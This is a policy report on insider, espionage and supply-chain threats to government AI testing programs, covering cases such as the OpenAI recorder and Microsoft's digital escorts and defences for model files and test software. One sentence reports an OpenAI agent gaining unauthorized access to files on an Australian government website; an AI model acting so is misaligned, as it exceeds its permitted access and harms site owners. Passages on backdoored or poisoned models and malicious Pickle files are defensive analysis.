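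Staff can take material out of a testing program if they can paste text from a test machine into an ordinary office program and upload it to a personal cloud account. A classified network with no internet connection prevents the upload, but people can still see the screen. The US Department of Justice alleges that an engineer couple photographed hundreds of work screens containing the secrets of Google and another company, including about 24 the night before a trip to Iran in December 2023. Photographing a screen involves no file transfer that a company's software could detect, so the usual remedy is to keep phones out of the room. Classified facilities do this routinely, but it would be a nuisance in the offices where much unclassified testing takes place.

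### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, on October 9. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and the details that follow are allegations.

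The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that investigators say they found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer might have such material for ordinary reasons. Prosecutors suggested in October that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. By November they had told the court they were not aware of any evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign state. Judge Alex Tse then released him on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now." OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, though the defense plans to ask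 for a delay.

If the allegations are true, the weak point was the building's physical security. Geo News reports that, according to the Justice Department, Alfozan had no authorization to enter the room. The room also had no camera when the device was installed, although cameras elsewhere showed him nearby many times. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to study the recorder and work out which employee had planted it. It found the device about two days after investigators believe he installed it, far sooner than Google caught Ding.

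Of the cases, this is the closest to government testing, because officials sometimes discussed sensitive information in that room, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which summarizes a Fortune report. A government can guard its own laboratory well and still lose secrets in a developer's conference room, where it doesn't control who enters. Agencies could avoid this by holding sensitive meetings only in rooms they have inspected.

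UA.News also reports that Alfozan allegedly used an internal OpenAI tool to ask about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and HUMAIN, a Saudi state AI company. An organization-wide search tool can undo least privilege by letting people find documents they would never have known to request. A testing program would create the same problem if it gave its staff an AI assistant trained on, or connected to, all its files.

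### Contractors inside government systems

Contractors often run the systems that hold an agency's records, so they can destroy the records as well as read them. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers who had worked for a company that stored data for dozens of federal agencies. Prosecutors alleged that after the company fired both men in February 2025, Muneeb deleted about 96 databases of government information, then asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. The brothers had already served prison sentences for earlier computer crimes involving the State Department.

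If the charges are accurate, the first failure was in hiring, since a check of court records would have turned up the earlier convictions. The second was that an employee's login still worked after the company had fired them. Testing programs are especially exposed to the second failure because a test may last only a few weeks and involve staff from a developer, a contractor and several agencies, who may all have moved on to the next model before anyone closes the accounts. Setting accounts to expire on the last day of the test would remove most of the risk, but a contractor that fires someone during the test would still have to cut off their access before telling them.

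Pistillo and colleagues list several older cases, including that of Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, who denied the city administrative control over parts of its network. Childs was a city employee, but the same risk exists in any small technical team, where one person may have sole administrative access. Because its budget is small, CAISSI may have few people who can run its test servers. Requiring two people to approve major changes would help, if CAISSI has enough staff to do so.

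Theft by contractors also has a long history at the NSA. Edward Snowden, who worked for the agency as a contractor, and Harold Martin, an IT specialist at a defense contractor, both held security clearances. Martin had access to highly classified information from several agencies and kept documents and digital files in his home and car.

### What a clearance checks

A security clearance is an official judgment that a person can be trusted with classified information. In the United States, ordinarily only citizens qualify, and an agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them. Applicants complete a long questionnaire about where they have lived and worked, their relatives and their foreign contacts. Investigators check records and, for the higher levels, interview people who know the applicant. Officials then weigh the results against common guidelines on matters such as foreign influence,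 debt, crime, drug and alcohol use and past handling of secrets.

Under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, the government now supplements this first judgment by continuously vetting people who hold clearances for new warning signs, such as an arrest. Agencies also monitor what users do on classified networks. Even people with clearances may see a particular secret only if they need it for their work.

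Even so, people with clearances committed many of the worst thefts of American secrets. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed counterintelligence secrets to Moscow over some two decades, and Ana Montes, who analyzed Cuba for the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Havana. Vetting relies mainly on records, so it can find an unpaid loan but not a resentment that develops later and leaves no trace until the person acts on it. Ding's case suggests the same limit. Prosecutors dated his talks with a Chinese startup to around June 2022, three years after Google hired him, so a check in 2019 could not have found them.

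Clearances are also poorly suited to some of the risks of AI testing. They mainly assess loyalty to the country, but a developer that submits a model also has to worry that testers may be loyal to its competitors. A patriotic official with no debts might still take a job at a rival company. A clearance doesn't show that a person is careful with files, either.

Because few people become malicious insiders, even a good screen makes many mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 10,000 applicants would misuse their access, and a screen catches eight of them while wrongly rejecting 5 percent of everyone else. It would turn away about 500 trustworthy people and still admit two who would misuse their access. Such errors are a reason to limit what each person can access even after they pass.

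Investigations can also take too long. A full one can take months, particularly for someone who has lived abroad or has many foreign contacts, while Executive Order 14409 gives the government at most 30 days with a covered model. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would also set a 30-day review, which could be extended by 30 days. An engineer whose paperwork starts when the model arrives could easily still be waiting when the test ends. An agency can grant temporary access while an investigation continues, but it then takes the risk of letting in someone it hasn't finished checking.

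This favors people who already have clearances. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer argues outside testing organizations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. National laboratories and large defense contractors have more cleared staff, but not necessarily the best AI researchers. An agency could sponsor clearances for a pool of specialists in advance, or have uncleared outsiders build the software and check it on harmless sample questions before cleared staff run the real ones. Both would take more planning than a surprise model release allows.

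### Should AI companies vet their staff in the same way?

Some of the people with the greatest access never enter a government building, so officials and researchers have begun to argue for stronger vetting inside AI companies. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, lists personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI access as a priority, though not among the ten most important. The case for government help with vetting is fairly strong, because a company can check an applicant's references but can't look in classified files to see whether the applicant has worked for a foreign intelligence service.

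Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, warned in an October letter to the Pentagon and the White House budget office that an insider at an AI company could reveal how the military uses the company's models, steal weights or plant a backdoor in a system that American forces depend on, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. He cited Ding's January conviction for economic espionage, which the judge had thrown out in August. Ding's remaining convictions show that an engineer at a leading company could steal for a long time unnoticed, but not that he was working for Beijing.

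In an interview reported by Mint, Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, argues more broadly that a spy doesn't need a whole model, because just knowing what a company is working on and who its partners are is useful. Her argument is plausible and fits the recorder case, but it means that vetting would have to cover far more people than the few who can access the weights. Kremer and Banks both draw particular attention to foreign nationals, and Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes the senator's concern about Chinese employees.

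The main objection to such vetting is that many researchers at American AI companies were born abroad, and a rule modeled on clearances would exclude those who are not yet citizens. It would have kept out Ding and Alfozan, who were both lawful permanent residents, but also every colleague in the same position who has done nothing wrong. Alfozan's lawyers say that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a naturalization interview scheduled for November 6, so the rule might not have applied to him a few weeks later. A citizenship requirement would not have excluded Hanssen, Montes, Snowden or Martin, who were all American citizens. Researchers who can't work in the United States may also take their skills to a competitor abroad, which would defeat part of the rule's purpose.

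Citizenship is a poor measure of trustworthiness, but that objection applies much less to vetting based on a person's role. In June 2026, Representative Jackson of Texas offered an amendment that took this approach. It would have had the Pentagon identify the roles, models and systems at its AI contractors that warrant extra security, and recommend vetting and monitoring based on how sensitive each person's access is. The guidance would have been voluntary. A company following it could, for example, investigate the 50 people who can copy its model weights but not the designers of its phone app. This would not catch someone who hides a recorder in a meeting room, but vetting everyone who can enter the building would be impractical.

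### S. 5601

The most developed proposal, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 (S. 5601), would rely on reporting. Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced it on September 29, the day before OpenAI found the recorder. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not law.

It would cover companies that have, or are seeking, Defense Department contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. A company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, or use a model from a company that did, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The leading developers could easily meet both conditions. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them.

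The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules. Covered companies would have to describe how they vet staff, control access, secure their supply chains, reduce insider threats and prevent theft of or tampering with their models. They would also have to report known or suspected incidents that materially affected the security of their models, such as espionage, sabotage or the theft of weights. They would submit all this with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. If anything presented an acute national security risk, companies would have to notify the department within 72 hours, and the Secretary would then have seven days to tell the House and Senate Armed Services committees. The bill also calls for voluntary guidance on reducing insider threats.

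Recertification has some value because security practices drift, and a company that has to sign a statement every three months is more likely to notice. But the bill covers defense suppliers rather than testing programs. It would not cover a small firm that writes chemistry questions for CAISI unless the firm also had large Pentagon contracts. It might not cover a developer that voluntarily gives the NSA a model to test but sells nothing to the military. The reporting duties apply to companies, so they would not cover government testers who mishandle a developer's model.

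Under S. 5601 the Pentagon would collect new reports from every covered company each quarter, and those reports would themselves be worth stealing. Delaney and colleagues warn that details of a company's defenses against insiders could help an insider evade them, and they recommend submitting such details to regulators confidentially. The Pentagon would therefore need to limit who could read the reports.

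The 72-hour rule also depends on someone noticing the problem. It could have brought the government in quickly after OpenAI found the recorder, if the company had judged the risk acute. In the Google case, the 72 hours would not have started until December 2023 at the earliest, seven months after the last upload alleged in the charges.

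## Foreign intelligence services and access by allies

Prosecutors have not proved that either the Google engineer or the OpenAI engineer worked for a foreign government. But a spy service that wanted American AI secrets would have good reason to target government testing programs as well as companies. A recruit at CAISI might reach unreleased models from five competing developers, along with notes on how to get past each one's safeguards, while a recruit at OpenAI can reach only OpenAI's models. CAISI also tests Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, so the Chinese government would like to know what its testers look for and what they have missed.

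A foreign intelligence service would be able to steal less if the weights stayed on the developers' servers. There is no publicly confirmed case of a foreign service penetrating CAISI or AISI. The argument that they are at risk is based on foreign services' incentives and on cases from related fields.

### Routes into a testing program

Recruitment often begins with a harmless offer. Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, approached a GE Aviation engineer with an invitation to give an expenses-paid talk at a Chinese university, and later asked him for technical information. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) describes Xu's wider campaign against American and French aviation companies, which used both hacking and recruits inside the companies from about 2013 to 2018. A federal jury convicted Xu in 2021. AI testers would be easy to approach in the same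 way because they give talks, publish papers and change jobs often.

A state can also use threats. Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, notes that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and concludes that Chinese researchers in America have "little choice but to comply." This is an overstatement, because the law gives Beijing little hold over someone in California unless it can reach their relatives or property, or the person when they visit China. Some researchers therefore face real pressure, but for others it is negligible. Mahmood also cites an estimate that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American companies took their first degrees in China and infers that they are probably Chinese nationals, but a degree doesn't show someone's current nationality.

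A state can get its own people hired instead of recruiting existing employees. North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at many American companies under stolen or borrowed identities, mainly to earn money. Accomplices in the United States receive the company laptops and install software that lets the real worker log in from abroad. US prosecutors say that one such worker opened export-controlled files at a California defense contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a Maryland man, pleaded guilty after he took a remote programming job on a Federal Aviation Administration contract and let someone in Shenyang, China, do the work. A firm that hires chemists online for a few weeks to write test questions could be deceived in the same way. Meeting each new worker in person and handing over the laptop there would make this deception much harder, but someone like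 Vong could still collect the laptop himself and let another person use it.

Investment is slower but may be legal. At a June 2026 hearing of the House China committee, lawmakers listed commercial investment alongside espionage and hacking as ways China acquires American technology, according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (2026). An investor with a board seat can ask about customers, products and technical problems without arousing suspicion. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith's written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, argues that a startup can become important to foreign spies before anyone in Washington has heard of it. Feith calls this crossing a "counterintelligence threshold" and says the government has no systematic way to notice when it happens. A small company that writes AI tests might cross that threshold as soon as it wins its first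 government contract.

Support staff abroad face a different risk, because the local government can detain them, question them and search their computers, whatever their citizenship and however honest they are. An agency may not know that these staff work on its systems, because they are employed by a supplier or a supplier's supplier.

### What witnesses told Congress

On July 21, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held an open hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. The hearing was part of a yearlong review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations and covered AI, drones, terrorism and biological threats, according to the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026). Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports what the four witnesses said about AI companies.

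Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the committee that intelligence agencies' secrets will always attract foreign spies, but that China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies." H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had fallen far behind because the fight against terrorism drew resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, said the range of targets had widened to include private companies and that AI would change how agencies detect human spies. Seth Jones, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said many individual states are poorly equipped to respond to Chinese spying.

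The witnesses are experienced, and their reasoning about motive is sound. But Defense One's account includes no new case of a spy inside an AI company, let alone a testing program. As background, it cites older thefts of military data and accusations that Chinese firms distilled American models. Jones's written testimony, *25 Years After 9/11*, cites the 2026 conviction of John Rogers, a former Federal Reserve adviser who Jones says collaborated with Chinese intelligence. That case supports the claim that China recruits people with government access, but the testimony doesn't name AI companies as targets. The witnesses may know of classified cases that they could not discuss in an open hearing.

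Feith, who testified separately, offered more specific evidence. He cited the Google case, in which the judge has since thrown out the espionage convictions, and an April White House statement that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distill American models. Distillation is a serious problem for developers, but it is little evidence of spies in testing programs, since anyone with a customer account can attempt it. Mahmood repeats a joke among AI researchers that their company is the leading Chinese AI lab because China must be spying on all of it. The joke shows that employees are worried, but it is poor evidence of theft because most of them would have no way of knowing.

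The witnesses wanted intelligence agencies to devote more resources to protecting AI companies. Defense One notes that the White House has told national security agencies to help, but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum research. Gekker and colleagues found similar demand among the experts they consulted, who ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and governments, and they disclose that it could profit from several of the recommendations. Feith and the paper both recommend that the government share classified warnings with AI companies. The companies could use the warnings, but more outsiders would hold government secrets.

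### Microsoft's digital escorts

In the best-documented case of foreign staff working close to sensitive American government systems, Microsoft used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, the news organization ProPublica reported in July 2025. The systems held no classified information, but some of their data was highly sensitive and directly supported military operations.

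Defense Department rules barred foreigners from handling such data directly. Microsoft's engineers were spread around the world, so the company used "digital escorts," Americans in the United States with security clearances, to enter commands for them. When something needed fixing, an engineer in China might explain the job to an escort and supply the commands, which the escort copied into the government cloud. In theory, the escort would notice anything suspicious and refuse to enter it.

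Critics, including former officials and people who had worked on the program, said the escorts could not do this because they knew much less than the engineers they supervised. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience, and a contractor advertised escort jobs at $18 an hour. A file whose name suggests a routine server repair can contain commands that create hidden access to the system, and someone who can't read the code can judge the file only by its name. Microsoft replied that the escorts had training, that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it had other safeguards, including an internal review of requests. The case shows an opportunity for espionage, but ProPublica did not identify a breach that came through the program.

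Microsoft announced within days that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department had sent the company a formal letter of concern, and he ordered an outside audit and a separate investigation. The department then barred cloud suppliers from using staff in China for this work and required escorts to have technical knowledge of the systems they supervise. In December Congress wrote a ban into the annual defense law, covering people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

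These changes address both weaknesses, but the one about competence probably matters more for AI testing. If a developer's model crashed on a government server and the only engineer who understood the fault worked in an allied country, the new Pentagon rules would not automatically exclude that engineer. An escort would need to know whether the proposed fix also changed the model's answers or sent test questions somewhere, which few people outside the developer could tell. The agency could first run the fix on a spare copy, using harmless questions, and compare the model's behavior before and after. That would catch most accidents, but not a change that takes effect only in particular circumstances.

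The case also shows how little an agency may know about its suppliers' staff. ProPublica later reported that Microsoft mentioned escorts in the security plan it gave the Defense Department, but not that they were supervising engineers in China. It also found that Microsoft had used foreign support staff, some of them in China, for the cloud systems of other departments, including parts of the Commerce Department. CAISI is part of Commerce, but nothing in the reporting connects its testing to those engineers.

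### The dispute over British access

The United States can give allies the access to AI systems that a hostile intelligence service would have to steal, but in 2026 it became less willing to do so. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. The ban also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the ban less than three weeks later.

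Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that AISI had both models before their release. Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on September 1 for a limited group of approved partners, but the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist.

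On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An unnamed senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said the rule was justified "because they're American companies" and was already policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

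Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, had written to a parliamentary committee about the missing model earlier that month. Anthropic had made clear at launch, he wrote, that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model," according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic has not explained its decision, and it is unclear whether the White House made its request before Mythos 5.1 came out. Politico's statement that the company appeared to have complied is an inference from the timing and from Anthropic's remark that it was working with the government to widen access.

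On October 12 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days. That count seems to start with Politico's report, which came out more than three weeks after American organizations got Mythos 5.1. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reports did not mention Google as a target of the request, so the announcement doesn't show that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express reports that Narayan, asked about future access, said a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

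### Who should see a model first?

The official gave the best reason for letting the United States see a model first. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is most dangerous before those flaws are repaired, so a head start gives defenders time to fix them. But British hospitals and power companies use much of the same software and need that time too. Narayan said advanced AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two British government pilots. Holding a model back from an ally delays that kind of work.

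Each additional institution is also another place secrets can leak from, and the United States cannot vet an ally's staff itself. During the Second World War, Britain sent the physicist Klaus Fuchs to Los Alamos as part of its scientific mission, and he passed the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. The American officials who admitted him had relied on British vetting. But Theodore Hall, an American at the same laboratory, also passed secrets to the Soviets. The comparison with AI testing is loose, because Fuchs knew how the bomb worked, whereas a spy at AISI could not have taken Astra's weights, which stayed with OpenAI.

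Another argument, which American officials have not made publicly, is that AISI has close ties to British intelligence. Allies don't share all their interests, and the US government might want to know what a model can do before another country's spies start using it.

The first argument for shared testing is AISI's skill. AISI is better funded than CAISI and quickly published findings on the first Mythos model. Other institutes, including in the United States, already use its testing software, Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so even an American-only review may depend partly on British work. A second team also finds flaws that the first misses. If each team independently had a 70 percent chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one would find it would be 91 percent. The real gain is probably smaller, because teams that share tools and methods tend to miss the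 same flaws.

Other countries also need evidence that they can examine. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* argues that governments don't want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. Their own systems are exposed. In 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to files on an Australian government website. The head of South Korea's institute said that the June ban had already unsettled the national institutes, and that delegates at a meeting in Seoul had asked Washington for earlier access to relevant information before it took similar steps (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

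A short head start with a fixed end would meet most of these concerns. For example, American agencies could have a covered model to themselves for the first 10 days of their 30-day window, and AISI could then test it through the developer's interface. British testers would still have almost three weeks, without another copy of the weights being made. The White House request reportedly set no deadline, so an ally could not plan its work or tell a delay from a refusal.

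### Nationality and ownership rules

Nationality rules are popular because an agency can check a passport in minutes, while judging a person's loyalty takes months and may still produce the wrong answer. Such rules exclude some people whom a hostile government could easily pressure, as well as intelligence officers who apply under their own names, and they would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos.

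Citizenship requirements do nothing about citizens who spy, and they can be little help against impostors. A worker using a stolen American identity will have American papers, and the requirement makes those papers more valuable. Vong was an American citizen, so checking his passport could not reveal that someone in China was doing his job. Microsoft's escort system failed for a related reason, because its rule covered the person who typed the commands while the person who wrote them was in another country.

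These rules often exclude people a testing program needs. A strict citizenship rule would bar AISI's British testers from joint work with CAISSI. It would also hinder work with Google DeepMind, which has an agreement with CAISSI but is based in London, because many of the engineers best able to explain a Gemini model to American testers are not American. Applying the rule to users as well as staff would be even harder. After the June directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. Anthropic responded to the directive the same day by turning off the models for everyone, including Americans.

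A rule against Chinese nationals would also be unfair to some of them, because it would treat a student who left China to escape its government the same as one who reports to it. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some speakers at the June hearing cautioned against broad anti-China measures, while others described decades of technology theft.

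Rules about where people work are easier to defend than rules about nationality. The ban that followed the Microsoft case applies to people in four countries, where a hostile government can search their computers or arrest them. That danger depends on location, so it is greater for an American engineer in Shanghai than for a Chinese engineer in Seattle. Location rules don't stop a government from putting pressure on an engineer abroad through relatives at home. They also work only if employers know where their remote staff are, and the companies that hired North Koreans did not.

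Governments also check companies for foreign ownership. An American contractor seeking access to classified information must declare its foreign interests, including any foreign holding of 5 percent or more of its shares. If a foreign owner could influence the company, the government can require protections before granting a clearance. Under the strictest arrangements, American citizens with clearances run the business and vote the owner's shares. Separately, a committee led by the Treasury can review foreign investments, including a minority stake in a sensitive technology company if the stake brings a board seat or access to non-public technical information. In Britain, an investor must notify the government before acquiring more than 25 percent of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI.

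These rules work best on large, visible holdings in companies that do classified work. Much of CAISSI's testing is unclassified, so a contractor might never have to make the declaration. A company's ownership is also a poor guide to where its equipment, staff and revenue come from. Feith gives the example of Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that makes servers for American AI companies and has extensive operations in China.

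A rule about foreign owners also does not cover American ones, who may have as much to gain. In June 2025 Meta, which builds its own AI models, bought 49 percent of Scale AI, four months after Scale agreed to develop tests with the American center. The shares were nonvoting, and there is no evidence that Meta saw any test questions. But a developer that owns part of the company writing the government's tests has an obvious interest in them, and a form limited to foreign shareholders would not record its stake. CAISSI could ask its suppliers to declare every large investor and customer, wherever they are from.

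## Break-ins through outside code, model files and connections

Vetting people and owners does little to stop attacks that honest people let in unknowingly. A developer's engineer may install an update that an attacker has altered, or a tester may download a model that someone poisoned during training. The attacker doesn't have to meet, recruit or threaten anyone in the testing program. The attack may come through a model file, ordinary software, a stolen login or a hidden behavior in the model itself, and a check that catches one of these will usually miss the others.

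### Model files that run code

A tester who queries a model through its developer's interface receives only answers, but one who tests a copy has to load a file. Some model file formats contain instructions as well as numbers, and the computer carries out those instructions as it loads the file. One widely used format of this kind is Pickle, the Python programming language's standard way of saving objects. Pickle uses the instructions to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to run any program.

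*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious models that researchers found on Hugging Face, a public site for hosting models. Some collected information about the victim's machine, some stole login details, and some gave the attacker remote control. On a government test machine, malicious code in such a model could reach anything the tester's account could, which might include test questions, other developers' models and passwords for other systems. The code would run before the tester asked the model any questions, so the test itself might show nothing unusual.

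The simplest defense is to accept only safe formats such as Safetensors, which store the weights as plain data. A company with a testing agreement could easily supply its model in such a format, but testers who study models from public sites have less choice. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found Pickle-based models in 9.3 percent of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A safe weights file also doesn't protect against malicious code that comes with it, and some models won't run without extra code.

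If a tester has to use a Pickle file, a restricted loader can limit the file to approved operations. The loader in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 repositories that offered only Pickle files and found that the loader would have blocked at least one model in 15 percent of them. Some library developers have therefore switched the protection off, so a tester may be unprotected without realizing it.

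Scanners inspect the file without loading it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25 percent) in tests by Qin and colleagues. Their own scanner, DITTO, wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of harmless models and caught all 92 malicious ones. People who get too many false alarms soon start to ignore them. DITTO may miss some attacks in practice, because the malicious models in the test used kinds of attack that its designers already knew about, and a foreign intelligence service would try to invent a new one.

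### Software libraries and test tools

Evaluators also rely on ordinary software to run a model, question it and score its answers. These programs depend on libraries, which are packages of shared code that people outside the agency write and update. An attacker who tampers with a popular library can reach every machine that installs the next version. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that such tampering can let attackers return later, run commands or copy data out. In a testing program, it could also change the scores. The damage could spread from one company's models to another's, because evaluators use the same tools on all of them, and to other countries, because institutes there use AISI's Inspect software.

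No such attack on a government AI testing program has become public, but the method has worked against governments before. Suspected Russian hackers broke into the Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in a campaign that was revealed in December 2020. The break-ins affected unclassified systems, according to Fortune (2020). The hackers' best-known route was an update to network-management software from the company SolarWinds. They had broken into the system SolarWinds used to build its software and inserted their own code. SolarWinds, unaware of the code, signed the update and sent it to thousands of customers.

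A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. Checking signatures stops an attacker who swaps a file on its way to the agency, but it did not stop the SolarWinds attack, because the hackers tampered with the software before the company signed it.

Reproducible builds address that weakness. Independent parties each turn the same source code into a finished program, and if the results differ, someone may have interfered with one of the builds. The comparison can't reveal malicious code in the source, since every copy would contain it. It is also impractical for the weights of a leading model. Repeating the training could cost tens of millions of dollars, and small differences in how the computers order their calculations would probably produce different weights. An agency can check that it received the weights the developer sent, but not whether someone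 tampered with the training or with the weights before they were sent.

An agency can also open each delivery on a separate intake machine, which holds no secrets and has no connection to the test network. Staff scan and run the software there and watch what it does before moving it to the real system. This catches careless attacks, but not code that stays inactive until a certain date or until it reaches a particular machine. A thorough inspection also takes time, which is scarce when the government has a model for at most 30 days.

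NIST, CAISI's parent agency, relied less on inspection when it ran outside code for TrojAI. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, set up that program to develop ways of finding hidden backdoors in AI models. Research teams sent NIST their detection software to run on government computers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls the submissions "somewhat untrusted code." NIST did not validate them, but it required each team to name a contact at its institution and ran each submission in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with the network disconnected. A named contact helps investigators after something goes wrong, but an honest contact may know nothing about a compromised library in the team's software.

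### Stolen logins and trusted connections

An attacker with an engineer's login can read or change whatever the engineer can, without having to smuggle in any software. A permanent connection between a developer's network and a government server creates a similar risk. An agency might set one up so the developer can repair its model quickly, but anyone who breaks into the developer's network may then be able to use the connection to get into the government's.

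NIST avoided permanent inbound connections in TrojAI. Its server checked an online folder for new submissions and fetched them, and no outside computer could connect to the server. This removes one way for intruders to get in, although the server can still fetch a malicious file.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen login. If the theft happens at a random moment during a 30-day test, a password valid for the whole test would work for another 15 days on average, while a login that expires after an hour would work for about 30 minutes. That is still enough time to copy a small file of test questions, and a thief who controls the engineer's laptop can wait for the engineer to log in again. The agency could reduce that risk by lending outside engineers its own secured laptops, though the engineers might then lack the tools they normally use for repairs.

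Hurel and colleagues' principles for outside testing include time-bound access, least privilege and "assume breach," which means designing each system as if an intruder had already entered another one. For example, a developer's login for repairing a model should not also open the folder that holds the test questions.

### The SharePoint intrusions

Attackers may not need a developer's login if the agency's own office software has a flaw. In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into at least 100 organizations, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which has worked with Anthropic on detecting nuclear misuse of AI. The Energy Department's press secretary confirmed the breach and said the attacks began affecting the department on July 18, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft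 SharePoint exploitation* (2025).

Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been exploiting the flaws since at least July 7, according to *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025). Microsoft issued security patches on July 19, the day after the attacks reached the department, so installing them promptly would not have prevented the first break-ins.

Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter, who said the attackers were not known to have compromised any sensitive or classified information at the NNSA. That was less than a week after the attack, when investigators may not have known its full extent. The attack also hit other parts of the Energy Department.

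Hackers used the same software to enter the Kansas City National Security Campus, which the contractor Honeywell runs for the NNSA and which makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. The department said the breach affected "a very small number of systems," which it later restored, according to ExecutiveBiz. Eberly writes in *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility* that the attackers reportedly reached only the plant's IT systems, not the equipment that makes the parts. The attackers' identity is less clear. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, a summary of a CSO Online report, mentions both Chinese state hackers and Russian criminals as possible attackers, and dates the break-in to August rather than July.

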